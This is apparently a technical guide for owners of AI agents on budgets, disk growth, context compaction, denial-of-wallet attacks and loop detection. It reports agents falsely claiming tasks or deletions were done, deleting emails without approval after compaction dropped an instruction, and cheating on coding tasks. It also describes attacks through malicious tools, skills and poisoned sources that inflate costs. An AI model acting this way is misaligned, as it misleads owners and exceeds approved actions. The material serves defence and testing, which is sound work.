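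Further training with a penalty for exceeding the budget improved both compliance and success. The trained agents learned to combine several requests in one turn when steps were scarce, making about 1.9 requests per turn with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The harshest penalty generally produced the best compliance, but agents trained with it solved fewer tasks. No method achieved perfect compliance in every setting.

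These findings are compatible, because an agent can use its budget more sensibly and still exceed it. The models also differ greatly in size, and larger models may comply better than the two that Lamb and colleagues tested. The result most owners can use is that a stated budget needs enforcement, since few of them can retrain a model.

Larger models have trouble with the related task of judging whether they can still finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, on four kinds of task. They then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether success had become impossible. All five models' estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

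Stopping a run when the model first answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't count the tokens used to ask the question, which are considerable on a long run because each question sends the context again. Asking every tenth turn would use about a tenth as many tokens and delay the answer by at most nine turns. Many failed runs never produced an answer of "impossible". With Opus 4.7, this rule would have stopped only 62 of 169 failed runs, and the other 107 would have continued until they reached a limit in the software.

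## Keeping records from filling the disk and crowding out memory

Limits on tokens, money, processor time and working memory do not stop an agent from filling its disk. Writing to a log uses no tokens, and a container with a hard memory limit can still write files until the volume is full. After that, the agent cannot save new memories. An agent can also lose earlier information through compaction while the disk is almost empty, so an owner needs controls for both.

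### How agents fill disks

Most of the growth comes from files that a program keeps adding to and never trims, such as logs, transcripts, saved attachments and the output of background commands. Caches, which hold copies of data for reuse, grow the same way if nothing deletes the old copies. The 13 entries on growing storage in Khan's catalogue come from five frameworks.

Transcripts grow quickly if the program stores every request to the model in full. In the earlier hundred-turn example, the 5.55 million tokens sent come to about 22 MB of text, but the conversation itself is only 0.42 MB. Storing only what each turn adds preserves nearly the same information in about a fiftieth of the space.

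The output of a background command grows at a rate that depends on how fast the command runs. A script that prints a 100-byte line every second writes 8.6 MB a day. If a fault makes it loop without pausing and print 10,000 lines a second, its output fills a 20 GB volume in under six hours.

Writing to a log can itself trigger more logging. *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?* (2026), an article from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, summarises a case from Claude Code's issue tracker. The program logged every operation that took longer than 75 milliseconds. Once the log file was large, adding a line also took longer than that, so each new entry triggered another. The folder reached 42 GB in seven days, compared with 2.8 MB on a healthy machine that Classmethod inspected. In another case, Claude Code's history of file changes reached 300 GB, compared with 12 MB on the healthy machine.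 Classmethod believes that current versions have fixed both faults.

Users of the code editor Cursor have reported similar growth in its caches. *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB inside OrbStack/Docker writable layers* describes two containers on a Mac that together held about 1.15 TB of cached files. Deleting the caches shrank the larger container from 1.08 TB to 15 GB. Containers keep their files on the host's disk, so one without a storage limit can use up space that other programs need. Cursor's saved snapshots had no limit either. A reply in *pack eating up disk space* calls this a known issue and advises deleting the snapshots by hand, which loses the saved checkpoints but not the user's code.

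Attachments can fill a disk even when the agent's software limits them. OSV's *GHSA-4g5x-2jfc-xm98* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an OpenClaw plugin for the chat service Tlon that bypassed OpenClaw's limits on the size and number of downloads, as well as its clean-up of them. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.31 and rated it low in severity because it could only make the agent unavailable.

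### A small file that wears out the drive

A program can damage a disk without filling it. *The 640 TB Silent Killer* (2026) describes a fault in OpenAI's Codex that a user reported in June 2026 after finding that about 37 TB had been written to his drive in 21 days. Codex was saving diagnostic messages at its most detailed level to a small database and ignoring the standard setting for reducing them. It added about 36,000 rows every 15 seconds and deleted the oldest rows whenever the total passed about 680,000.

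The file therefore stayed about the same size, and tools that measure disk space showed nothing unusual. At the reported rate, a year of use would write about 640 TB, more than the 600 TB of writes that makers of typical 1 TB drives guarantee. The log was also little use to investigators, because at that speed 680,000 rows cover less than five minutes.

OpenAI's fixes, in versions 0.142.0 and 0.143.0, reduced disk writes by about 85%. Someone who runs Codex constantly would still write around 96 TB a year. At that rate, a drive rated for 600 TB of writes would last about six years.

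The same logging filled some users' disks. *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open* describes a script its author wrote to clear the database's journal (a side file that holds recent changes) and end the Codex processes. The script had to end them because, on Linux and macOS, deleting a file does not free its space while a program has it open.

### What fails when no space is left

An agent with a full disk can still call the model, so it keeps running and costing money. Any write that needs new space fails with the error ENOSPC ("no space left on device"). A new line in a memory file is lost unless the agent or its program notices the error and saves the text somewhere else.

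Overwriting a file is more dangerous than adding to it, because many programs empty the old file before writing the new version. If the disk is full, the old contents are lost and the new ones can't be saved. According to *Prevent Claude Code Temp File Accumulation*, a page by the maker of an add-on tool, this can happen to Claude Code's configuration file when the temporary folder fills up. The file is left empty, and the user loses saved logins and project settings. A safer program writes the new version to a separate file, checks it, and then replaces the old file with it. This needs enough free space for both copies.

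When the disk is full, a database usually cancels any change it cannot complete. This protects existing records, but new ones cannot be saved. Deleting old records may not help right away, because the database needs some space to log the deletion and often keeps the freed space inside its own file.

The agent's program then makes the shortage worse by retrying the failed write and logging each failure, so any space the owner frees may fill up again within minutes. If the log is on the full disk, the program may also be unable to record why it failed. *fix(logging): cap file logs with configurable maxFileBytes* made OpenClaw stop writing to a log file once it reached 500 MB, to protect the disk from "repeated error storms".

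When the disk fills, the owner may notice only that the agent has stopped replying. Winstand describes such a case in *My Telegram bot stopped replying after OpenClaw 2026.6.1*. The log contained an ENOSPC ("no space left on device") error, though the model and the recent update had seemed the likely causes.

An agent may also report that it has saved something when it has not. A script can ignore a failed write and finish normally, leaving the model with no sign that anything went wrong. Shapira and colleagues recorded several agents reporting that tasks were finished when the state of the system showed otherwise, though none of those cases involved a full disk. The agent's program should therefore check an important file by reading it back after writing it and comparing it with the intended text, rather than by asking the model whether the save worked.

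This check matters most for the notes that OpenClaw has the model save just before compaction. If saving them fails, a cautiously designed program would pause the run until the save succeeds.

### How a growing memory file fills the context

Bau Lab counted 71 writes to the main memory files of three agents over 22 days, or about one per agent per day. If each write adds 200 tokens, an agent's file would reach 73,000 tokens after a year. The file would take up about 300 KB of disk, but loading it on each of 100 turns a day would use 7.3 million tokens a day. At the earlier price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $36.50 a day before caching.

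OpenClaw's default cut-off of 20,000 characters per file would stop this growth after about 25 days, when the cost reached $2.50 a day. Text beyond the cut-off would reach the model only if the agent searched for it, so the owner would save money but the agent would appear to forget.

Without a cut-off, the memory file also makes compaction more frequent, which gives the agent more chances to lose information. Suppose a program compacts a 200,000-token context window when it reaches 180,000 tokens, fixed instructions take up 5,000 tokens, and each turn adds 1,000. Ignoring the length of the summaries, the program compacts about every 175 turns. With the 73,000-token memory file loaded, it compacts about every 102 turns.

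An agent can instead store facts outside the context and retrieve only those that a turn needs. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared the cost of this with that of resending a history of about 100,000 tokens, including the discount for caching. Over ten turns, the store cost 5.7 cents and the full history cost 5.9 cents. Over 20 turns, the store was 26% cheaper. However, the store can return only the facts that the program extracted.

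Agents' memory stores also need limits. *Agent Memory* (2026) found that some memory systems used up to nine times as much space as others to store the same million tokens of history. In systems where a model rereads old notes to merge in new ones, token use also grew faster than the store. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test in which agents whose memories only ever grew did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Removing contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

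### What compaction loses

Compaction removes a larger share of a long history than of a short one. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) tested four models and found that their summaries stayed nearly the same length however much text they summarised. A 2,000-token summary is 4% of a 50,000-token conversation, but 1% of a 200,000-token one.

In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about medicines, compressed them to about a 37th of their length, and then asked about 20 of them. The model answered 40% correctly and said that it no longer had the information for the other 60%. It made nothing up, which is reassuring, but 20 questions is a small sample. The result may also be too favourable. A 3,000-character summary has room for only about 55 such facts word for word, so the model probably relied on patterns in the data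 or on what it already knew about medicines, which it could not do with an owner's private arrangements.

Losing an instruction can do more harm than losing a fact. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. The test was prompted by a reported case of a deleted inbox, and the agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before its context was compacted into a summary. When the user told it to continue after compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced unapproved deletions to 13 sessions.

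In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed such instructions in conversations, most of them about 100,000 tokens long, and found that the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. The rate depended heavily on the model and the kind of conversation. Summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses in real coding sessions. They identified 269 user instructions in 44 sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped some kinds of instruction more often than others.

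| Kind of instruction | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave out or leave alone | 36.8% |
| All kinds | 19% |

The gap between 17% and 81% of instructions kept is probably due more to the models than to the artificial placement of instructions. When Wang and colleagues used instructions already present in real software tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%. Many of their summaries came from small or older models, while the sessions that Salle and colleagues studied came from Claude Code. Both studies used language models to judge whether an instruction had survived, and the measured loss in the coding sessions was 24.5% with a second judge, instead of 19%.

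Repeated compaction adds to the loss. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65. Averaged over all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so they did not start because a summary had left out the rules.

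Compaction often drops instructions about how to work, such as stopping rules, so the owner should put the stopping rule in a short file that the program loads on every turn. Wang and colleagues built a similar safeguard, which extracts such instructions, stores them separately and adds them back after each summary. It kept over 90% of the instructions.

Saving the whole history to disk is a weaker remedy. When Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where to find the file, two models reproduced research papers about as well as before, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. The saved history would still help an investigator, but an agent may not reread it when it needs to.

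### A log on a 20 GB volume

Suppose a faulty agent starts logging to an empty 20 GB volume at 18:00 on a Friday. It adds 5 MB a minute to its log, slightly more than the 4.2 MB a minute that Claude Code's debug log averaged in the case above.

| Time | Size of the log | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 21:20 | 1 GB | An alert for growth of 1 GB within a day goes off |
| Sunday 23:20 | 16 GB | An alert at 80% full goes off |
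| Monday 12:40 | 20 GB | The volume is full, after 2.8 days |

The alert at 80% gives the owner 13 hours and 20 minutes to respond. An owner who sees it at eight on Monday morning has less than five hours left. For a volume of size V, an alert at a fraction a and a log that grows at rate r, the warning time is

(1 − a) · V / r

If the log grew at 50 MB a minute, the owner would have only 80 minutes between the 80% alert and a full disk. The growth alert goes off after the log grows by 1 GB, however fast it grows. At 5 MB a minute, that is two days before the 80% alert. Files already on the volume make the disk reach 80% and fill up sooner, but they don't change the time between the two.

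Log rotation prevents the disk from filling in this example. The program closes a log when it reaches a set size, starts a new one and deletes the oldest. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway logging*, the current default is 100 MB per file with five older files kept, so the log uses at most 600 MB, or 3% of the volume. That covers the last 100 to 120 minutes at 5 MB a minute, or up to 120 days at a normal 5 MB a day.

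By Monday, rotation would have deleted every entry from Friday evening, when the fault began. OpenClaw's earlier rule, which stopped writing at 500 MB, would have kept only the first 100 minutes. An investigator needs both the beginning and the end, so a better rule keeps the first file after each restart and rotates the rest. OpenClaw also starts a new log each day, and the owner should check that it deletes old logs. If they stayed on the disk, at up to 600 MB a day, they could still fill the volume in about 33 days.

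### Controls and what each prevents

| Control | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage quota per agent | One agent using space that other programs need | The agent's own writes failing at the quota |
| Quota per outside contact | One person using up the agent's whole quota | The same person writing from many addresses |
| Log rotation | Endless growth of a log | Loss of old entries, and wear from constant writing |
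| Maximum size per file, attachment and log entry | A few very large items filling the disk | Many small items |
| Retention period | Old files accumulating for months | Fast growth within the period |
| Separate volume for memory | Logs and attachments blocking new memories | Growth of the memory itself |
| Reserved free space | Having no room to clean up | The disk filling again afterwards |
| Alerts on fullness, growth and data written | The owner finding out too late | Any of the growth |

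The operating system should enforce the agent's quota, because limits in the agent's own program apply only to code that checks them, and the Tlon plugin shows how one code path can skip that check. The quota should also cover the number of files, since a volume can reach its file limit while it still has free space. One Claude Code user found 823 leftover temporary files.

A quota of 50 MB per contact would have blocked the sixth 10 MB attachment in the laboratory's email test. The mail server would have had to enforce it, because a message takes up space there before the agent sees it. Someone with several addresses could still exceed 50 MB, so the owner also needs a combined quota for all outside contacts, for example 1 GB.

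Log entries need a maximum length because strangers can sometimes control what goes into them. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) reports that OpenClaw used to copy certain details of failed connections into its log without limiting their length. Anyone who could reach the program over the network could therefore write to the log without logging in. Version 2026.2.13 fixed this.

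Splitting a disk into volumes keeps logs from crowding out memory, but each volume is smaller than the whole disk and fills sooner. In *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache*, a user describes shell commands failing because a cache had filled 80% of a 3.6 GB temporary volume. The owner should measure normal use, some of which is there from the start, before choosing the sizes. For example, Willison (2026) found that OpenAI's desktop app keeps 1.7 GB of supporting software in a cache folder, which would be 8.5% of a 20 GB volume.

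A simple way to reserve disk space is to create a 1 GB file that contains nothing useful and delete it in an emergency. The owner should stop the program that is filling the disk before deleting the file, or the program will fill the freed space too.

Catching the Codex fault would have required an alert on the amount of data written per day. None of the size limits would have caught it, because the file was not growing. On Linux, a control group's `io.max` setting can also limit how fast a program writes to a disk.

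### Keeping enough for an investigation

Investigators want complete logs, but the controls above delete them. The owner can resolve much of this conflict by keeping the record of the agent's actions separate from the diagnostic messages. Ash made 2,489 tool calls on 1 February. If each call took a 500-byte entry, the record for that day would take 1.2 MB. A year at that pace would take about 450 MB, while the faulty log in the example writes 7.2 GB a day.

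Shah and Kathrotia list what such a record needs. For each action, it should include the time, who or what initiated it, the approval that covered it and the source of the information the agent used. They cite a study which found that the agent logs it examined rarely included approvals and never included times. For each compaction, the record should show which instructions the summary kept and where to find the full transcript. The program around the model should write these entries, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

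The agent must not be able to change or delete the record. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a separate store in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so later changes can be detected. The store can be on another machine or with a logging service. Full transcripts often contain private information and belong in an encrypted store that few people can open. OpenClaw masks passwords and access keys in its logs by default but doesn't recognise every kind of private information.

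| Record | Where to keep it | A reasonable starting period |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, approvals and limits reached | A separate store that the agent cannot change | One year, or longer if the law requires it |
| Full transcripts | An encrypted store with restricted access | 90 days, or as long as a memory based on them exists |
| Diagnostic logs | The agent's disk, with rotation | A few days |
| Attachments | The agent's disk, within the contact's quota | Until the task ends |

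The exception for transcripts comes from Shah and Kathrotia, who point out that nobody can trace a memory to its source once the source is gone. If an agent never deletes memories, its owner can't delete the old transcripts they came from, which is another reason to give memories an expiry date.

Sending records elsewhere moves the storage problem to another machine. If the connection fails, entries queue on the agent's disk until it reconnects. The queue needs its own size limit and reserved space that diagnostic messages cannot use. An agent that can spend money or delete data should stop acting when it can no longer record its actions, but an alert is enough for an agent that only reads news.

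Only the owner should be able to start a lasting record. If someone else asks for one, the agent should pass the request to the owner with a proposed size limit and end date. It can still keep a short note for the current task. The program should enforce the owner-only rule by blocking writes to long-term memory in conversations with outsiders, since an agent may agree to a polite request despite its instructions.

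Each memory should also include the name of the person it came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging memories preserved a claim but lost the restrictions that came with its source, so an agent could later mistake a stranger's remark for an owner's instruction. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

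Deleting information on request needs the same care. When Alex demanded that Ash delete his name, Ash removed it from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the name was still in the context of the current session. To delete something completely, the owner has to remove it from the memory files, end the sessions that contain it, and check the stored transcripts, logs and backups.

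## Testing the limits against hostile input

A limit that copes with an agent's own mistakes may fail against someone who wants to waste the owner's money. Agents act on text they receive, including emails, web pages, shared documents and results from outside tools, so anyone who can write one of these may be able to start work at the owner's expense without a password. The relay between Ash and Flux began with a request from a person who owned neither agent.

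The ten large emails that stopped the mail server amounted to a denial-of-service attack. A denial-of-wallet attack instead runs up the bill while the system keeps working. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Billable State* that Kelly and colleagues formalised the idea in 2021 for cloud services that charge by use.

A spending cap can turn a denial of wallet into a denial of service. Under the $70 monthly cap in the earlier example, a stranger who triggers 15 runs that each reach their $4.50 limit uses up $67.50, which leaves enough for about one more daily task that month. The cap reduces the owner's financial loss but leaves them with almost no use of the agent until the next month. A separate budget for work that outsiders start, say $10 a month, keeps the rest available for the owner.

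### Attacks through third-party tools

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem, describes attacks that amplify agents' failures by getting them to repeat actions or take irrelevant ones. An owner would probably notice an agent that kept failing. But several newer attacks waste resources while letting the agent finish its task, so a correct result doesn't show that the run was normal.

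Many of these attacks work through third-party tools, which agents often connect to through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for exchanging requests and results. Zhang and colleagues list the increases that other researchers have measured. *Beyond Max Tokens* reports up to 658 times as many output tokens as in a normal run, and a study of tools that send agents into loops reports up to 142 times as many tokens. *Clawdrain* tested a malicious skill in a realistic OpenClaw installation and found an increase of six to seven times, or about nine times in the worst configuration. These attacks differ too much to compare directly, but the OpenClaw figure suggests that the largest published ratios are not typical.

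A tool can also raise the bill without causing many extra calls, because the program resends the tool's result on every later turn. The program resends a 10,000-token result 95 times if it arrives on turn 5 of a 100-turn run. That adds 950,000 input tokens, or $4.75 at the price assumed earlier, before caching.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in 243 runs with six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times that of the first call, partly because the sessions started from requests of only 2–10 tokens. The costs are easier to interpret. At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40 and the most expensive harmless one $0.025. The median attack session cost about $0.72 and the median harmless one about $0.014. Prices were available for only nine harmless sessions,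 so the normal range is uncertain. Several of the models were old by 2026, and newer ones may react differently.

### Which defences held

The researchers tested four limits that the agent program checks before it sends a tool's result back to the model: the size of the context, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks when the researchers replayed them under strict, medium and loose settings. In live tests, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and a provider's size limit had already blocked the other two.

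The growth check usually acted first. At the medium setting, it raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens raised none and caught all six types of attack, but it acted later. On average, it acted between the fourth and fifth turns, while a slightly adjusted growth check acted between the second and third. Such a low ceiling suits only short jobs, since the ordinary hundred-turn run in the earlier example reaches 105,000 tokens. A coding agent that opens a long file can trigger the growth check at the medium setting, because the file can add more than 10,000 tokens in one turn.

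Some limits did far more harm to ordinary work than others. In one test, a fixed limit of five tool-using turns in a row interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows, each of which needed 8–12 steps. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, an agent completed 13 of 24 tasks. It completed 22 when the program released more money, up to 16 cents in total, after independently verifying progress. The average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. Zhang and colleagues credit the progress checks, but they didn't test a flat cap of 16 cents, which might have done as well on these harmless tasks. Unlike a flat cap, progress checks prevent an attacker from unlocking the extra money just by keeping the agent busy.

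Shortening old tool results also helped. The program used fixed rules, without calling a model, to replace them with brief summaries. Keeping the full text raised the average cost by 21–30% on tasks that didn't need it. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. When the program deleted the old results instead, agents completed 2 of 12 with each provider.

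### Hosted agents that keep checking

The company that runs an agent can be the victim too. Many businesses sell access to an agent for a flat subscription and pay the model provider themselves, so a malicious customer can cost them more than the subscription brings in. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing a customer's request with a tool the customer had submitted. The request and the tool together led the agent to keep checking on background work after it had finished its real task. The tool's reports were accurate, and each call to it ended normally.

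The main targets were Qwen3.8-27B, Nemotron-3-Super, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Anthropic's Sonnet-5. In the most extreme case, the number of requests grew nearly 94-fold. In another, the number of calls rose from five to 200 in all three repetitions. Yu and colleagues chose tasks and attacks that produced large increases, so these figures show how bad the problem can get rather than what an average attempt achieves.

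Several defences missed the attack. The MCP scanners raised no alerts about the tools tested, and every run passed the checks on the original task. Reviewing the tool and the request separately could not reveal a problem that appeared only when the agent used them together. The 200-call run ended because it reached its limit of 200 iterations. A limit of 20 calls for that kind of task would have kept the increase to four times instead of 40.

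### A simulated research agent

In September 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a demonstration of fan-out, in which a poisoned source keeps giving a research agent more topics to investigate. SC Media, a security news site, reports that an agent without a recursion limit or call budget made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker made one call, which cost $0.02.

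Forcepoint chose both the 500-call cap and the price of 2 cents per call, so the $10 total follows from its own settings. It also used a simulated tool instead of a live website, and said it had not yet seen this attack in real use. The demonstration shows how the controls work, but not how much an attack would cost. The protected agent had all three controls, so the comparison doesn't show which of them were necessary. An owner would also need to know whether the agent could still write a useful report after one call, because an attacker could easily abuse a breaker that stops all research at the first long reading list.

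The scenario came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its category "unbounded consumption" covers applications that lack proper controls on the resources they use. The category rose from tenth place in the 2025 list to sixth in 2026. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of security experts worked on the new edition, drawing on thousands of real incidents. The ranking therefore reflects more than laboratory attacks, but it doesn't measure how often agents use too many resources.

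SC Media quotes an OWASP example of a long session in which the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100. No single request looks expensive enough to trigger a rate limit, but if the cost rises steadily, the whole session costs about $25.

Commenting on the 2026 list for the security company ReversingLabs, Eilon Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, timeouts, limits on parallel work and circuit breakers. Forcepoint gives similar advice and adds that a company should record which user, key or tool caused each cost. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh points out that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. A company therefore needs to name someone to investigate unexplained rises in spending.

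### Bounded Autonomy

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) combine many of these controls in one design. They assume that an attacker can alter tool results, documents and error messages but cannot reach the software that controls the agent.

That software divides a task into a fixed set of subtasks before the agent starts. Each subtask gets one token budget, based on harmless earlier runs, and the agent can't get another by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask. The software counts a subtask as complete only after checking the result itself, for example by looking up an order in the shop's database.

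Every model call passes through a gateway that first reserves tokens for it, as with the budget reservations described earlier. This keeps the whole run within its total cap if the model provider enforces the maximum reply length and reports token use correctly.

The design also sets aside a tenth of the cap for recovery. With a cap of 1 million tokens, 900,000 are for normal work and 100,000 are for resuming subtasks that ran out of budget or got stuck. The agent gets at most three recovery attempts in a run, and nothing refills the reserve. Without these limits, an attacker could keep causing failures to obtain new budgets.

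Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 tasks, most of them in customer service. The comparison agent divided tasks into subtasks in the same way but had none of the new protections. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash, with each attack at its strongest.

| Condition | Average tokens without the defence | Average tokens with it | Tasks solved, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% and 76% |
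| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the defence |
| Unwanted text that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The defence barely hindered ordinary tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and no attack, the protected agent had a success rate of 86%, compared with 83% for the unprotected agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens. Results varied by task type. On telecom tasks, for example, the defence increased token use by 9.1% with Qwen and 4.6% with DeepSeek.

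After subtracting normal use, the Qwen figures show that the defence removed about 96% of the extra token use caused by oversized results, 65% of that caused by persistent text and 29% of that caused by false errors. The last figure is weak evidence of how the defence would handle a tool that never works, because Chen and colleagues injected at most four errors per task. Four errors raised the unprotected agent's token use by only 22%.

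The main drawback was that, at the highest level of the persistent-text attack, the protected agent saved tokens but solved fewer tasks. An attacker who failed to increase costs could therefore still disrupt the service. The recovery reserve prevented much worse disruption. Across all levels of attack, agents with the reserve solved 55–64% of tasks, depending on the type of attack, while agents without it solved 21–31%.

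The design suits a business that handles the same kinds of request every day and can check each result in a database. A personal assistant with open-ended tasks usually has neither a fixed list of subtasks nor a reliable way to verify them. Its owner can still adopt the simpler parts, such as a single budget for the whole request and a recovery allowance that never refills. The study used attacks fixed in advance, and someone who knew the defence might find a more effective attack.

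### A test plan

The owner should test the limits on a copy of the installed agent, since a setting may not apply to every path through the program. The copy should have test accounts, fake contacts and a hard spending limit of a few dollars set at the provider. It also needs its own small disk volume, so that a failed test cannot fill the real disk.

A model may stop by itself before it reaches the limit, as Ash did after checking files for three minutes, and then the test doesn't show whether the limit works. A programmer can therefore test first with a short script in place of the model. The script costs nothing to run, always requests another tool call and reports made-up token use. The programmer can then repeat the test with the real model to see whether the agent reports the stop honestly.

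Suppose the copy is limited to 20 model calls, 30 tool calls, $1 and ten minutes per request, and to 50 MB of attachments per contact. The tests should be able to go far beyond these limits.

| Test | What the agent faces | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Input that never runs out | A fake source that always has another page | The run stops within all four request limits, keeps what it has found and reports that the search is incomplete |
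| A tool that always fails | A fake tool that returns an error every time | The tool's log shows no more than the permitted attempts, counting retries and sub-agents, and the agent reports a failure |
| A tool that always suggests another call | A fake tool that gives the answer and then proposes more work | The agent delivers the answer, and any further calls come out of the same 30 |
| Oversized attachments | One file above the size limit, then many files just below it | The program rejects the large file before it reaches the model, storage stops growing at 50 MB, and mail from other contacts still arrives |
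| Two agents told to answer each other | A conversation in which every message requires a reply | The exchange ends at its message limit, and later messages in it don't start a model call |

Each test is passed only if the owner also receives a message naming the limit, no background program is still running, and the agent answers an ordinary request from its owner soon afterwards. The last condition detects a limit that saves money by shutting out everyone. The owner should take the number of calls from the fake tool's log and the cost from the provider's usage page, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

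The owner should also run the endless source in five sessions at once under a shared $1 budget, since parallel calls can overspend a budget that a single session stays within. In the test with two agents, the owner should restart one of them halfway through to check that the message counter continues from its previous value instead of starting again from zero.

The limits must also allow normal work. Replaying recorded everyday tasks will reveal a cap that is too tight, such as the five-turn limit that interrupted all 60 workflows. Tests with a real model need repeating because its behaviour varies. Even 20 passes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. An update to the agent program, the model or a plugin can change how a limit works, so the owner should rerun the scripted tests after each update.

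## Recognising a stuck agent and shutting it down

A limit stops a runaway agent only after it has used up its allowance. An agent that gets stuck after spending 50 cents of a $4.50 budget can still waste $4, and a script it left running in the background may never reach a limit. An owner who recognises a stuck agent can stop it sooner. But stuck agents and working agents produce much the same activity, so a rule strict enough to catch every stuck agent will also interrupt some working ones.

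### Why models repeat themselves

A language model generates each word from the text in its context, and a phrase that is already there becomes more likely to appear again. Xu and colleagues (2022) showed that in models that write prose, each repetition of a sentence makes another more likely. The studies of reasoning models by Duan, Pipis and their colleagues, described earlier, point to self-reinforcing attention patterns and the avoidance of harder steps. For example, an agent with two conflicting sources can put off judging between them by searching again.

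Training may also narrow a model's choices. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, reduces the variety of its answers. Making the model choose its words more randomly may not break loops. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on programming problems that an agent solves by calling tools. The share of runs containing a loop rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, although the agent also solved slightly more problems.

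Agents also repeat themselves because they lose track of what they have done. Chen and colleagues sampled an agent's next action at 300 points, with and without the record of its latest completed call in the context. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Compacting the history removes such records, and it raised the share of runs with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%.

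Keeping the record helps but does not solve the problem. In a quarter of the compacted runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Adding a list of every action already tried to the summary did not help either: 62.7% of those runs contained a loop. These percentages are probably higher than an owner would see in practice, because the researchers compacted the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens, a small fraction of a modern context window. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, also looped more often with summaries (61.9% of runs) than with the full history (33.1%) on 139 tasks long enough to need compaction.

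### The simplest loop detector

Chen and colleagues define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. If a is the call at a given step and o is its result, the detector stores the pair

x = (a, o)

and flags the step if the same pair has occurred at any earlier step. Differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments do not count, but the result has to match character for character.

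In one example, the agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. One tool found the next unvisited server, and another marked a server as visited.

| Call | Result | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Find an unvisited server, starting at row 3, column 0 | Server at 3,0 | No |
| Several other calls | New information | No |
| Find an unvisited server, starting at row 3, column 0 | Server at 3,0 | Yes |
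| Find an unvisited server, starting at row 3, column 0 | Server at 3,0 | Yes |
| Mark the server at 3,0 as visited | New step | No |

The search could only return the same server until the agent marked it. After that, the same search would have returned a different server or none, and the detector would not have flagged the search. The detector requires no task-specific information and no second model, so a programmer can add it to most agent programs in a few lines of code.

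Runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one in all six models compared. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its runs with loops and 68% of those without, and the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 48% and 12%. The loops may not have caused all of the extra failures. Hard tasks take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to loop, and the agent would fail many of these tasks anyway.

### What training on loops achieved

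The detector can also supply training data. Chen and colleagues paired each looping action with the first later action in the same run that broke the loop. In the server example, the repeated search is the bad choice and marking the server is the good one. They then trained the model to prefer the good choice in the same situation, which required no labels showing which tasks the agent had solved.

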